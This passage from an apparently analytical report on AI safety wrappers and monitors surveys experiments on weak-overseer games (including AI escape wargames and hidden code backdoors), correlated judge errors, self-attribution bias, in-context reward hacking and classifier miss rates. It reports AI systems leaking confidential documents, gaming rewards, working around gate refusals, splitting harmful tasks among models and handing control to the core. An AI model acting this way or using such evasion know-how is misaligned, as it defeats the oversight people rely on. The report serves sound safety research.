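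### Why anyone would keep the untrusted agent

The 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, because a weaker one might be easy to evade. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted AI, when the trusted guardrail has similar abilities and probably costs about as much to run.

The safety case doesn't respond to the objection directly, but the two papers on Scientist AI suggest some answers. First, a predictor only returns probabilities, while companies want systems that write software and run errands. Second, companies may build agents whatever the risks, and the 2025 proposal offers the guardrail partly for that situation. Neither fully answers the objection. A scaffold could use the predictor to estimate which of several actions would work best and then take that action, and LawZero is working on agents of this kind. If these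 agents worked well, developers could use them to replace the untrusted core instead of wrapping it.

Ball and colleagues also doubt the plan to have one Scientist AI check another. They say it is unclear why a Scientist AI needs a second one as a filter if the design already makes it trustworthy. The toxin example provides a good answer. An honest predictor would truthfully tell a murderer whether a recipe works, so something still has to check what the answer would be used for.

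They also argue that judging harm may require agency, because sometimes the only way to find out how harmful an action is may be to carry it out. An honest predictor could report high uncertainty about such an action, and the guardrail could then block it. This is abstention again, so some work doesn't get done, and it succeeds only if the predictor recognises that it doesn't know how harmful the action is.

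In the simple model earlier in this report, *R(c)* is at least *c* if a guardrail has to match its core in capability. Scientist AI therefore gains nothing from checking being easier than acting. Its whole benefit would come from raising *T*, the level up to which people can trust a wrapper without an overseer. If the assumptions held at every level of capability, *T* would have no upper limit, and the strong-wrapper branch of the argument would fail.

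For now, the proposal mostly turns the alignment problem into assumptions about training. Developers would no longer have to give the wrapper good values, but they would have to sort the records correctly, get close enough to the posterior, define the harm and show that dangerous predictors stay rare. Some of this is easier to check than a system's values. For example, an auditor can read the training code to see whether it rewards the consequences of answers, and researchers can test whether the predictor separates facts from claims. It is much harder to show that dangerous predictors are rare, and the argument that training won't produce a hidden goal depends mostly on that assumption.

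## Experiments in which a weaker model judges or corrects a stronger one

Scientist AI is meant to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, but most wrappers will be weaker than their cores. The dilemma implies that a weaker wrapper eventually fails, but it doesn't specify how large the gap has to be. Researchers have begun to measure this on small tasks, along with how much extra reviewers help.

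### Four games between a Guard and a Houdini

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between two language models, a Guard that tries to keep control and a Houdini that tries to get past it. Up to 14 models played both roles against one another, and each received two Elo scores per game, one for each role.

Elo is the rating system used in chess, and only the difference between two players' scores matters. If the gap is *d* points, the weaker player wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), which is 36 percent for a gap of 100 points and about 9 percent for a gap of 400.

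For general capability, Engels and colleagues used each model's Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They then fitted lines to show how skill in each role rises with general capability. If the Guard's line is steeper, oversight gets easier as both players improve. They tested four games:

- In Mafia, a party game, five Guards try to work out which player is the Houdini and vote it out before it has eliminated too many of them. Both roles improve with capability, and the Guards improve faster.
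- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question and the Guard decides who is right. More capable models are better judges, but they don't win more debates.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malfunction in a program that still has to pass its tests, and the Guard inspects the code. Houdinis gain much more from capability than Guards do.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months, while the Guard plays the company's monitor. A third model tells the story and decides whether the AI got out. Guards improve with capability, but Houdinis hardly do.

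Backdoor Code is the closest of these games to the script with the hidden password line, and its result looks the most worrying. Stronger Houdinis won more often, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the Guard. The backdoors were also simpler than real exploits and often obvious to people, so the game doesn't show what happens when a core can hide harm well.

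The capability a wrapper needs, *R(c)*, can level off in a game where extra capability stops helping, such as tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. Engels and colleagues found such a plateau in a simple counting game, where models stopped improving once they had found the best strategy. The Houdini lines in Debate and Wargames are also flat, but it would be rash to read the Wargames line in the same way. The models all used similar strategies in the story, which may be why the stronger ones escaped no more often. A model that can invent a good escape for a narrator also might not be able to carry it out.

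### Chains of overseers

Engels and colleagues also worked out when a chain of overseers helps. In their model, each newly overseen model becomes the Guard for the next, and the Guard has to win at every step.

Suppose that both roles gain one point of skill for each point of general capability, and that a Guard has an advantage of *A* points over an equally capable Houdini. A chain of *n* steps across a total gap of *G* then succeeds with probability

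(1 + 10^((*G*/*n* − *A*)/400))^(−*n*)

With a gap of 400 points and no advantage for the overseer, one step succeeds 9 percent of the time and two steps 6 percent. With an advantage of 400 points, one step succeeds 50 percent of the time, two steps 58 percent and three steps 56 percent. A chain of steps therefore helps only if the task favours the overseer, and even then too many steps lower the success rate.

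Using the lines they had fitted, Engels and colleagues estimated how often the best chain would succeed across a gap of 400 points.

| Game | Success of the best chain | Role that gains more from capability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Guard |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Houdini |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Guard |

At this gap, the judges in debate are barely better than chance. Debate looks far better than the other games because a judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates, while random play almost never wins the other games. Encouragingly, judges improved with capability on three of the four sets of questions, while debaters didn't. On the fourth, neither role improved much.

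These success rates are projections that assume the fitted lines continue beyond the data. The 14 models span only 274 points, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points above it. Engels and colleagues instructed the Houdinis to deceive but didn't train them or the Guards for their roles. A small model trained for one kind of review might therefore do better than its general score suggests.

A chain also requires turning each Houdini into a reliable Guard before the next step, which the games don't include. Catching a Houdini stops one bad action but doesn't make the Houdini trustworthy.

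### Judges who defer

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had weak language models judge stronger ones on many tasks. They compared debate with simpler arrangements, including "open consultancy", in which one strong model chooses an answer and argues for it. In a later study of human judges, open consultancy was hard to beat reliably.

That later study, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), explains part of the difficulty. A judge who knows that a model is usually right can do well by agreeing with it. If the model is right 75 percent of the time, a judge who always agrees is also right 75 percent of the time, but catches none of the model's errors and so is useless as a wrapper.

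Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave them hard questions that required specialist knowledge. They could discuss each question with a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75 percent of them, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This gave no overall advantage, but it did improve accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. Those questions matter most for a wrapper, so the result is more useful than it would seem from the overall figure.

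In the second study, people checked long answers from the same model by searching online, and one group also got research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more optimistic experiment from 2022, in which people who talked to a model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, the participants were less likely to be right if they talked to the model for more than one turn. They may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That works as long as people know things that the model doesn't, and this advantage shrinks as models improve.

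In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), models graded other models' answers using only their own knowledge. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A weak reviewer of a strong core will therefore reject some of the core's best work and approve the errors they share.

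In the software test by Overman and Bayati, a cautious wrapper made up for poor judges. Each reviewer saw only the patch and four random files from the project. The wrapper stayed near its target rate of harm with one to ten reviewers, and adding reviewers mostly made it more precise. When the share of sabotaged patches suddenly rose from 20 to 80 percent, the wrapper stayed within about 2 points of the target, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold went well above it. But the wrapper relies on finding out afterwards which patches were harmful, so the test provides little evidence about whether a weak judge can recognise harm in advance.

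### Small models that correct larger ones

A reviewer can also rewrite an answer instead of judging it. Aligner (2024) trained small language models to rewrite the answers of larger ones. Each training example has a question, an answer and an improved version of that answer, so the small model learns what to change and doesn't have to produce a good answer from scratch. Because it needs only the text, it can correct a model even when its developers can't access that model's internals.

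A corrector comes close to the small, separately trained model that cousin_it hoped would make a large one safe, although it doesn't decide when to call the core or what to ask it. It works best on faults visible in the text, such as an insult or instructions for making a poison. A small corrector can remove those without knowing more chemistry than the core. It is much less likely to repair a subtle flaw in a plan to reorganise a company's files, because it would have to notice the flaw first. Training also requires somebody who can write or recognise the improved answer, which brings back the first premise of the dilemma.

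Language models are bad at correcting themselves, which is one reason to make the corrector a separate model. Tsui and colleagues found that models often fail to fix an error in their own output but fix the same error when it comes from an outside source.

### Going easy on their own work

The same weakness appears when models judge whether an action is safe. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code patches and other actions. Sometimes a model received the action in a fresh conversation, as text from a user. In other cases the model had just produced the action, and rated it in the same reply or in answer to a follow-up question. The models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own.

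In one test, Khullar and colleagues had the models write patches for real software problems and rate how likely they were to work. They measured how often a randomly chosen working patch was rated above a randomly chosen failing one. The figure was 99 percent when the models gave the rating in a fresh conversation, 92 percent when they gave it in answer to a follow-up question, and 89 percent when they gave it in the same reply as the patch. The models mostly inflated the ratings of bad patches.

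Some of the effects were much larger. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the code. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but as 0 after it had leaked the document. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

The bias depended on the model's own earlier turn in the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference if the patch appeared in a fresh conversation. The bias was also much weaker when the model rated another model's work in the same format. Testing a reviewer on a fixed set of examples can therefore mislead developers, because the reviewer can separate good patches from bad ones almost perfectly in the test and then do worse on its own patches in actual use.

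The bias is easy to avoid by moving the action into a new conversation, as Herd's design already does with its fresh instances. Khullar and colleagues used simple, short tasks, so it isn't clear how strong the bias is in long ones. But the bias doesn't require a hidden goal, so a reviewer that isn't scheming can still let its own harmful actions through, much as a scheming one would.

### Different models, same mistakes

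A fresh conversation removes this bias but not the errors that every copy of a model makes. Using a different model should help with those, as Herd suggested, but models from different companies share many errors.

Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend, and also found that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although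 the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51 percent against 41 percent.

This trend matters for the dilemma because the obvious fix for a weak wrapper is a more capable one. If capable models make similar mistakes, a more capable wrapper will correctly interpret more of what the core does, but a larger share of the wrapper's remaining mistakes will be ones the core also makes.

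Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the number is

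*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2. Adding more similar judges can't raise it above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member 71.8 percent. People also disagree about many of these sentences, which may account for some of the shared errors. But on a different task, choosing the better of two answers, the panel was worth only 2.0 judges.

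*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat higher figure, with ten judges providing about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't simply explain which judges erred together, so a developer can't count on models from different companies to be independent reviewers. A wrapper that looks for signs of doubt may also miss the shared errors. In a small exploratory test on 46 hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

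Developers may do better if they measure how different the models are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a compression program to compare the writing of 38 models. Such a program can detect patterns that two models share even when their answers differ in meaning. They then compared the models' errors on ten unrelated sets of questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement in error, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 on average and the most different pairs 0.086. Choosing different models therefore roughly halved the above-chance agreement in error but didn't remove it.

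### What three reviewers are worth

Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 percent of harmful actions, and one objection is enough to block an action. If their errors are independent, only 0.1 percent of harmful actions get past all three.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses have a common cause, such as a type of attack that was missing from all their training data. This cause makes all three miss in 5 percent of cases. In the other 95 percent, each reviewer independently misses about 5.3 percent, which keeps its total miss rate at 10 percent. The chance that all three miss is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5 percent. That is 50 times the chance if all their misses were independent, and only a twofold improvement on a single reviewer.

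Reliability engineers call the share of failures that have a common cause the beta factor, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies it to AI reviewers. The table shows how often all the reviewers miss the same problem if each one misses 10 percent of problems.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Three reviewers | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
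| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical common-cause shares of about 1 to 10 percent for well-designed redundant equipment. A majority vote, which *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models in a similar way, is weaker still, because an action gets through if as few as two of the three reviewers miss it. With the same numbers, that happens 2.8 percent of the time if errors are independent and 5.8 percent if half have a common cause.

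A share of one half is realistic for language models. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested gates on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5 percent. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1 percent of the actions, but both missed 5.2 percent, which corresponds to a common share of about 46 percent. By Yang's counts, three Claude judges together missed 26 of the 560 actions, or 4.6 percent, so the third judge from the same family added little. Adding GPT-5.5, a different company's model, reduced this to five actions, although in eight of the 21 additional catches it only referred the action to a person.

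Pairing a judge with plain code worked even better. A layer of 174 rules that search the action's text for dangerous patterns missed 13.4 percent on its own. The rules are crude, but they fail for different reasons than a language model does, so the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3 percent, almost exactly what independent errors would give.

Yang also found that a gate's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds to a combination of gates. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, yet caught nothing new when added to three judges. A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86 percent of the harmful actions by itself, but for each trio of judges, it still caught two or three that the trio had missed. Developers deciding whether to add another gate should therefore test the whole combination.

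But on a set of actions from areas that the default rules didn't target, such as cloud accounts and databases, the rule layer missed 52.9 percent.

All of these rates also hold only if nobody picks actions to exploit the reviewers. The actions Yang tested came from fixed test sets, and no attacker adapted to the gates. If the reviewers all miss the same 5 percent of harmful actions, a capable core that has worked out which ones they miss can choose one of those every time, while a careless agent would do so only one time in twenty.

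## Experiments on what the wrapper itself becomes

The reviewers in those tests only judged what another model proposed. cousin_it wanted a small model to run the whole system, and guessed that it would stay stunted because it could rely on the core. According to the strong-wrapper branch of the argument, a wrapper capable enough for the job would also have abilities nobody intended. Since late 2025, researchers have trained several small models to direct larger ones, and their results are relevant to both predictions.

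### Small models that direct large ones

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a director with 8 billion parameters, starting from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The director runs in an ordinary agent loop for up to 50 turns. Its tools include web search, a program that runs code, and other language models, the strongest of which is GPT-5. The director decides which model to call, what to ask it and when to stop.

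Su and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning. Only attempts that succeed at the task earn a reward, which can also depend on the attempt's cost, the time it took and how well the choice of tools matched the user's stated preferences.

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a director with 7 billion parameters, the Conductor, which reads the question and writes a complete plan of up to five steps before any worker has answered. Each step names a worker, gives it an instruction in plain English and determines whether that worker can read the earlier answers. For a programming problem, the plan might have one model devise an algorithm and another write the code. The last worker's answer goes straight to the user. In training, the Conductor received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a wrong one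 and 0 for a plan that the software couldn't read.

Sakana AI, the Japanese company behind the Conductor, has since built two commercial directors. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes the simpler one, Fugu, which only picks the model that handles each turn and doesn't write any text. A small added component turns the network's internal state into a score for each worker, and Fugu picks the worker with the highest score. Sakana AI first trained Fugu to predict which workers do best on which questions. It then tried many slightly altered versions on longer tasks and combined the ones that completed the most. The other director, Fugu-Ultra, writes plans like the Conductor's and was trained with the same reward.

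The table compares the directors with the best of their workers on six benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many subjects, and FRAMES questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and the other three test programming and command-line work.

| Director | Benchmark | With the director | Best single worker |
|---|---|---|---|
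| ToolOrchestra | Humanity's Last Exam | 37.1 | 35.1 (GPT-5) |
| ToolOrchestra | FRAMES | 76.3 | 74.0 (GPT-5) |
| Conductor | LiveCodeBench | 83.9 | 82.9 (GPT-5) |
| Conductor | GPQA Diamond | 87.5 | 84.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Fugu | Terminal Bench 2.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| Fugu | SWE-Bench Pro | 59.0 | 69.2 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Fugu-Ultra | SWE-Bench Pro | 73.7 | 69.2 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Fugu-Ultra | Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 49.8 (Claude Opus 4.8) |

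Most of the margins are small. Across Sakana AI's 11 benchmarks, Fugu-Ultra beat its best worker on seven, tied on one and lost on three. Sakana AI used scores reported by the workers' developers where it could, so the test conditions may differ. ToolOrchestra's clearest advantage is cost, at about 9 cents a question compared with 30 cents for GPT-5 with search and code. It also scored 80.2 on a customer-service benchmark where Su and colleagues measured 77.7 for GPT-5. OpenAI had reported 84.2 for GPT-5, but Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce that score.

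Even so, a small model can get good work out of much more capable ones. It doesn't have to understand their answers, because during training someone else knew which answers were right.

### What the director can do alone

Measuring what directors can do without their workers would help show whether they stay stunted. Su and colleagues measured this for Qwen3-8B before they trained it.

| Set-up | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES |
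|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 3.2 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with search and code | 4.7 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-8B directing larger models, untrained | 30.6 | 68.9 |
| The trained director with larger models | 37.1 | 76.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from access to the larger models rather than from training in how to direct them. On the exam, access alone adds about 26 points, and training then adds 6.5.

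The trained director's performance also depends heavily on which models it uses as workers. When Su and colleagues replaced them with models that weren't used in its training, and left out GPT-5, its exam score fell from 37.1 to 22.0. It still beat every other director they tried with the new workers. If it had learned to do most of the work itself, its score should have fallen much less.

Both results fit cousin_it's guess, but neither tests it properly. The guess is about what training does to the wrapper, and Su and colleagues didn't test the trained director alone. Someone could give it the exam without its workers and compare the result with 3.2. A better experiment would also train a second copy of Qwen3-8B on the same tasks without any workers. If the guess is right, the second copy should end up better than the director at working alone.

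There is some reason to doubt the guess when calls cost money. Training reduced Qwen3-8B's calls to GPT-5 from about 6.0 per task to 1.6, and its total calls to language models from 8.4 to 4.9, while its scores rose. Perhaps it only learned to ask better questions. But a director that can work out an answer by itself saves the price of a call, so a reward for low cost encourages the abilities that cousin_it hoped the wrapper wouldn't develop.

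cousin_it's proposal also had only one core, whereas these directors gain a lot from having several. Nielsen and colleagues tested this by making GPT-5 do every step of the Conductor's plans. The average over three benchmarks was 69.8, compared with 68.6 for GPT-5 alone and 72.9 for the Conductor with all its workers. Directing a single core was therefore worth about one point, and being able to choose among different models was worth another three.

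The wrapper's size also matters, though less than its training. Nielsen and colleagues trained a Conductor with 3 billion parameters, and it learned to choose the same mix of workers as the 7-billion-parameter version. But it wrote worse instructions and solved fewer programming problems. In one case it told the first worker not to explain its answer, which left the next worker with little to check. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as directors without special training, averaged 70.0 and 71.6 on four benchmarks, while the trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.6. A small wrapper can therefore direct well, but developers who want the highest score still have a reason to make it bigger.

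### Abilities that appeared in training

The Conductor is far from superhuman, but some of its behaviors come close to being emergent abilities. Early in training, it gave workers sensible instructions but rarely had one check another's work. By the end, it was using planners and checkers and writing longer plans for harder problems, although the reward depended only on a readable plan and a correct answer.

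The Conductor's prompt contains four worked examples, some of which show one model checking another's answer. When Nielsen and colleagues trained a version without the examples, it scored 54.9 on programming problems, compared with 64.3 for the version with them. Training seems to have taught the Conductor when to use the methods shown in its prompt, and perhaps how to extend them.

Some of the Conductor's plans are more worrying for anyone who wants a safety wrapper, because they assign the Conductor's own job of dividing the task and directing the other models to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nielsen and colleagues call this strategy one of their personal favourites, and it makes sense if only a correct answer matters, because Gemini may well be the better planner. But a safety wrapper that did this would hand control to the model it was supposed to control. Rewarding task success doesn't stop a wrapper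 that relies on the core for knowledge from relying on it for decisions too.

In the file store example, a director rewarded for freeing space could request a deletion plan from the core and then carry it out, while nominally remaining in charge.

The basic Conductor also never reads what the workers write, so a worker can't persuade it to do anything, but it can't detect a harmful answer either. Nielsen and colleagues trained a second version that reads the final answer and can start another round of work, which raised its average on three benchmarks from 61.9 to 63.0. A safety wrapper would need to read answers too, which would expose it to whatever the core put in them.

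A director also controls how much information each worker gets. In one of Sakana AI's examples, Fugu-Ultra had to break a cipher for a benchmark. It had Claude Opus 4.8 build a first version of the attack, then had GPT-5.5 redo the mathematics from the beginning. This was a legitimate test, but a director could divide a harmful task in a similar way, giving harmless-looking parts to models that would refuse the whole task. This could happen even if none of the workers were misaligned.

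### What training for task success leaves out

Sakana AI and Nielsen et al. trained their directors to complete tasks, not to keep a system safe. Their results therefore don't show whether a small director is easier to align than a large core, the claim the original proposal depends on.

ToolOrchestra comes a little closer, because its reward also counts the user's preferences. In one of its examples, an employee explains that the company's server holds confidential information and asks the director to avoid outside services as far as possible. Su and colleagues convert such a request into a weight for each tool. If an attempt solves the task, its reward is

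*R* = *p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*m*ₙ

and otherwise it is zero. For a tool, *m* is how often the director used it, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *p* is the user's weight for it. Correctness, cost and speed have terms of the same kind. In the example, local search and two open models that the company can run itself have a weight of 1, and web search and OpenAI's models have a weight of 0.

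With a weight of 0, a call to an outside service neither raises nor lowers the reward. A director that solves the task with local models and also sends one confidential file to OpenAI gets the same reward for its local calls as one that sends nothing. A director can even raise its reward by calling the local models more often than it needs to, because cost also has a weight of 0.

The trained director followed preferences better than its competitors, scoring 46.7 on the exam questions against 40.2 for Claude Opus 4.1, the next best. But this score comes from a similar formula, so it doesn't penalise a leak either. If the employee's request matters, a few lines of code that block outside calls would be much safer. The example also shows how easily a reward can miss part of what a user wants, even when the director is small and communicates in text.

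### Harm from a loop with no intelligence of its own

A wrapper can change what the core does without having any intelligence of its own. Pan's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026), describes experiments from 2024 that used a simple feedback loop to show a model the results of its earlier attempts and have it try again. Over repeated rounds, the model did better on the goal it was given but also caused more harm, although nobody trained it or changed the network. Pan calls this in-context reward hacking.

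In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets and revised them over several rounds to make them more engaging. The tweets became more engaging but also more toxic, and toxicity increased with more rounds. Explicitly telling GPT-4 to avoid toxic tweets didn't prevent this. When Pan repeated the experiment with the Claude 3 models, the larger ones showed the effect more strongly. Competition among four GPT-4 agents also raised engagement and toxicity, much as the landlords' agents might push up each other's rents.

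The tweets got worse because the model kept improving its output. An agent can also change its whole approach when something goes wrong. Pan tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a simulated environment where they used tools and sometimes received error messages. Both models used the messages to recover and finish more tasks, but they took more unsafe actions as they tried to get around more errors.

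The same could happen with gating wrappers, because a blocked action looks to the agent much like any other error. If the gate refuses to delete a folder of contracts, the agent might try moving the contracts to a temporary folder that another program empties every night. Each refusal gives the agent a reason to try something more unusual, which the gate may be less prepared to judge. Pan's experiment covered errors in general, so it doesn't show how often a gate's refusals would have this effect. A gate could limit the problem by stopping the agent after a few refusals and calling a person.

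These models are old, and the amounts of harm probably don't carry over to current ones, but agents still work by running this kind of loop. The result also undermines part of the strong-wrapper branch, because the wrapper here was a few lines of code and the new behaviour came from the code and the core together.

Developers who test the core with single prompts would miss problems that arise only when it runs in a loop. Pan recommends testing agents over more rounds of feedback, with several kinds of loop and unusual events. A developer who replaces the loop would have to test the system again, even if the core stays the same.

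Training for results can add to the problem. Pan also describes text adventure games in which agents earned points for reaching goals. Agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximise their points behaved less ethically than agents that acted at random, and tended to deceive and seek power. It was hard to predict which harms would follow from a particular goal. Instructing language-model agents to behave ethically reduced the harm they caused. Trained directors like the Conductor learn from a similar kind of reward, so they may pick up harmful behaviour long before they become superhuman.

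### When a more elaborate wrapper does worse

Adding structure to a wrapper doesn't reliably improve performance. If a wrapper divides a job into too many steps, or restricts the agent's choices too tightly at each step, the agent can succeed less often than it would with a looser plan. Specifying only the first few steps and leaving the rest to the agent sometimes works better.

GPT-5 scored 35.1 on Humanity's Last Exam with search and code, but only 21.2 when Su and colleagues also let it call other models. It passed much of the work to GPT-5-mini, a weaker version of itself. When Nielsen and colleagues had GPT-5 direct other models in place of the Conductor, it averaged 60.0 with seven workers and 70.0 with only the three strongest. With seven, it often gave the final check to a weak model, which spoiled the answer's format.

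Extra review can also do harm. Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, had three models criticise and revise their own answers on two benchmarks. A single round lowered accuracy in five of the six model-benchmark pairs. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy on programming problems fell from 86.7 to 79.3 percent after one round and to 73.3 percent after several. The tests used only 50 problems per benchmark, so some smaller differences may be noise.

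Developers may weaken a review that is too burdensome, as Herd feared, so they should measure how each added check affects the agent's ordinary work as well as how much harm it catches.

### What it costs to keep a wrapper simple

A wrapper in fixed code has no abilities of its own to worry about, though the loop it runs may still need testing. Meng and Zhang's experiments give some idea of what developers lose by using one. In their own system, ODSA, a language model never answers the question itself but directs workers, which are fresh copies of it. It can only request a new solution, have a worker compare several existing ones, or accept a solution, which another worker then tries to refute.

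Meng and Zhang compared this with a fixed procedure in which the model answers a question several times and one more call combines the answers. They gave both methods roughly the same budget, between 8 and 22 times that of a single answer. The last row of the table averages the six results.

| Model and benchmark | Single answer | Fixed procedure | Directed by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, Humanity's Last Exam | 42.7 | 60.7 | 60.7 |
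| GPT-OSS-120B, Humanity's Last Exam | 45.3 | 52.7 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 62.0 | 69.3 | 75.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, LiveCodeBench | 81.3 | 90.0 | 95.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, LiveCodeBench | 86.7 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, LiveCodeBench | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| **Average** | **69.5** | **76.9** | **78.4** |

The fixed procedure provides 7.4 of the 9 points that the director adds on average, so using fixed code lowers the score very little on questions like these. It would probably lower the score more on a task such as cleaning up the file store, where the right next step depends on what the agent has just found.

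The wrapper can be simpler still if a formula chooses the answer. In *OrchSLM*, Zhang and Yao (2026) had seven small models answer each question several times without communicating with each other. The formula weights each model in proportion to its past accuracy raised to a power *κ*, then adds up the weighted support for each answer. All the models count equally when *κ* = 0, while at *κ* = 2 a model that is right 80 percent of the time counts four times as much as one that is right 40 percent of the time.

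On GPQA, at least one of the seven models gave the right answer to 78.5 percent of the questions, but the best version of the formula chose it for only 43.3 percent. The formula's simplicity doesn't explain the whole 35-point gap, because each question has four options and seven models guessing at random would include the right answer 87 percent of the time. Mathematics problems without options are harder to get right by luck. On those, at least one model was right for 85.4 percent and the formula chose the right answer for 79.4 percent, so a perfect judge could have added at most six points. Adding more models didn't close the gap, since accuracy usually peaked with three or four.

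If the wrapper does contain a model, developers can keep it simpler by training it less. With an untrained director, ToolOrchestra would score 6.5 points lower on Humanity's Last Exam, and each question would cost about three times as much to answer. Developers can also restrict what the model is able to output. Fugu can only choose a worker, so it can't write a clever plan or hand the planning over to Gemini. This restriction lowers its average score over the 11 benchmarks by about 2.5 points compared with Fugu-Ultra. More than half of that loss comes from SWE-Bench Pro, where Fugu scored ten points lower than Claude Opus 4.8 would have alone.

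A wrapper also stays simple only if it can't rewrite itself. Once it changes its own code, the tests developers ran on the old version may no longer apply. One of Sakana AI's experiments with an ordinary program suggests that the gains from rewriting could be large. Fugu-Ultra wrote a program to find the reading order of characters scattered across classical Japanese letters. In each round it proposed several new versions, a search procedure scored them against an expert's reading, and the best went on to the next round. The score rose from 0.116 for a simple starting rule to 0.776.

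The same procedure could rewrite a wrapper, and it would keep whatever raised the score. If the score measured how much space the agent freed, versions without the check for contracts would score higher, and the search would drop the check even if no model intended harm. Developers could prevent this and still allow some rewriting by keeping the gate and the scoring program outside the code that the search can change. People would then have to improve those two parts by hand.

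## What wrappers in use have caught and missed

Claude Code's auto mode already has a gate that the agent isn't supposed to change, since its default rules forbid the agent to alter its own permission settings. Developers use this gate on real projects, and Anthropic and outside researchers have measured how often it blocks actions it should allow or lets harmful ones through.

### How auto mode decides, and how often it errs

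The classifier in auto mode works in two stages. A fast filter reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and outputs only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model rereads the text and reasons step by step before deciding. A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and alerts a person.

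In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Error counted | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real oversteps | overstep allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | leak allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 810 false alarms in every 10,000 ordinary actions, but it also approves some dangerous actions that the fast filter had stopped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion, but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. A gate therefore needs to assess what the user wants as well as what the core is doing.

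The 17 percent miss rate is about nine actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate for oversteps of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The 52 also include only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so they leave out any overstep that nobody noticed. If there were 20 unnoticed oversteps and the classifier missed them all, its miss rate would be 40 percent. Any count from real use has this weakness, because people can only count the misses they notice.

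### Ten thousand actions

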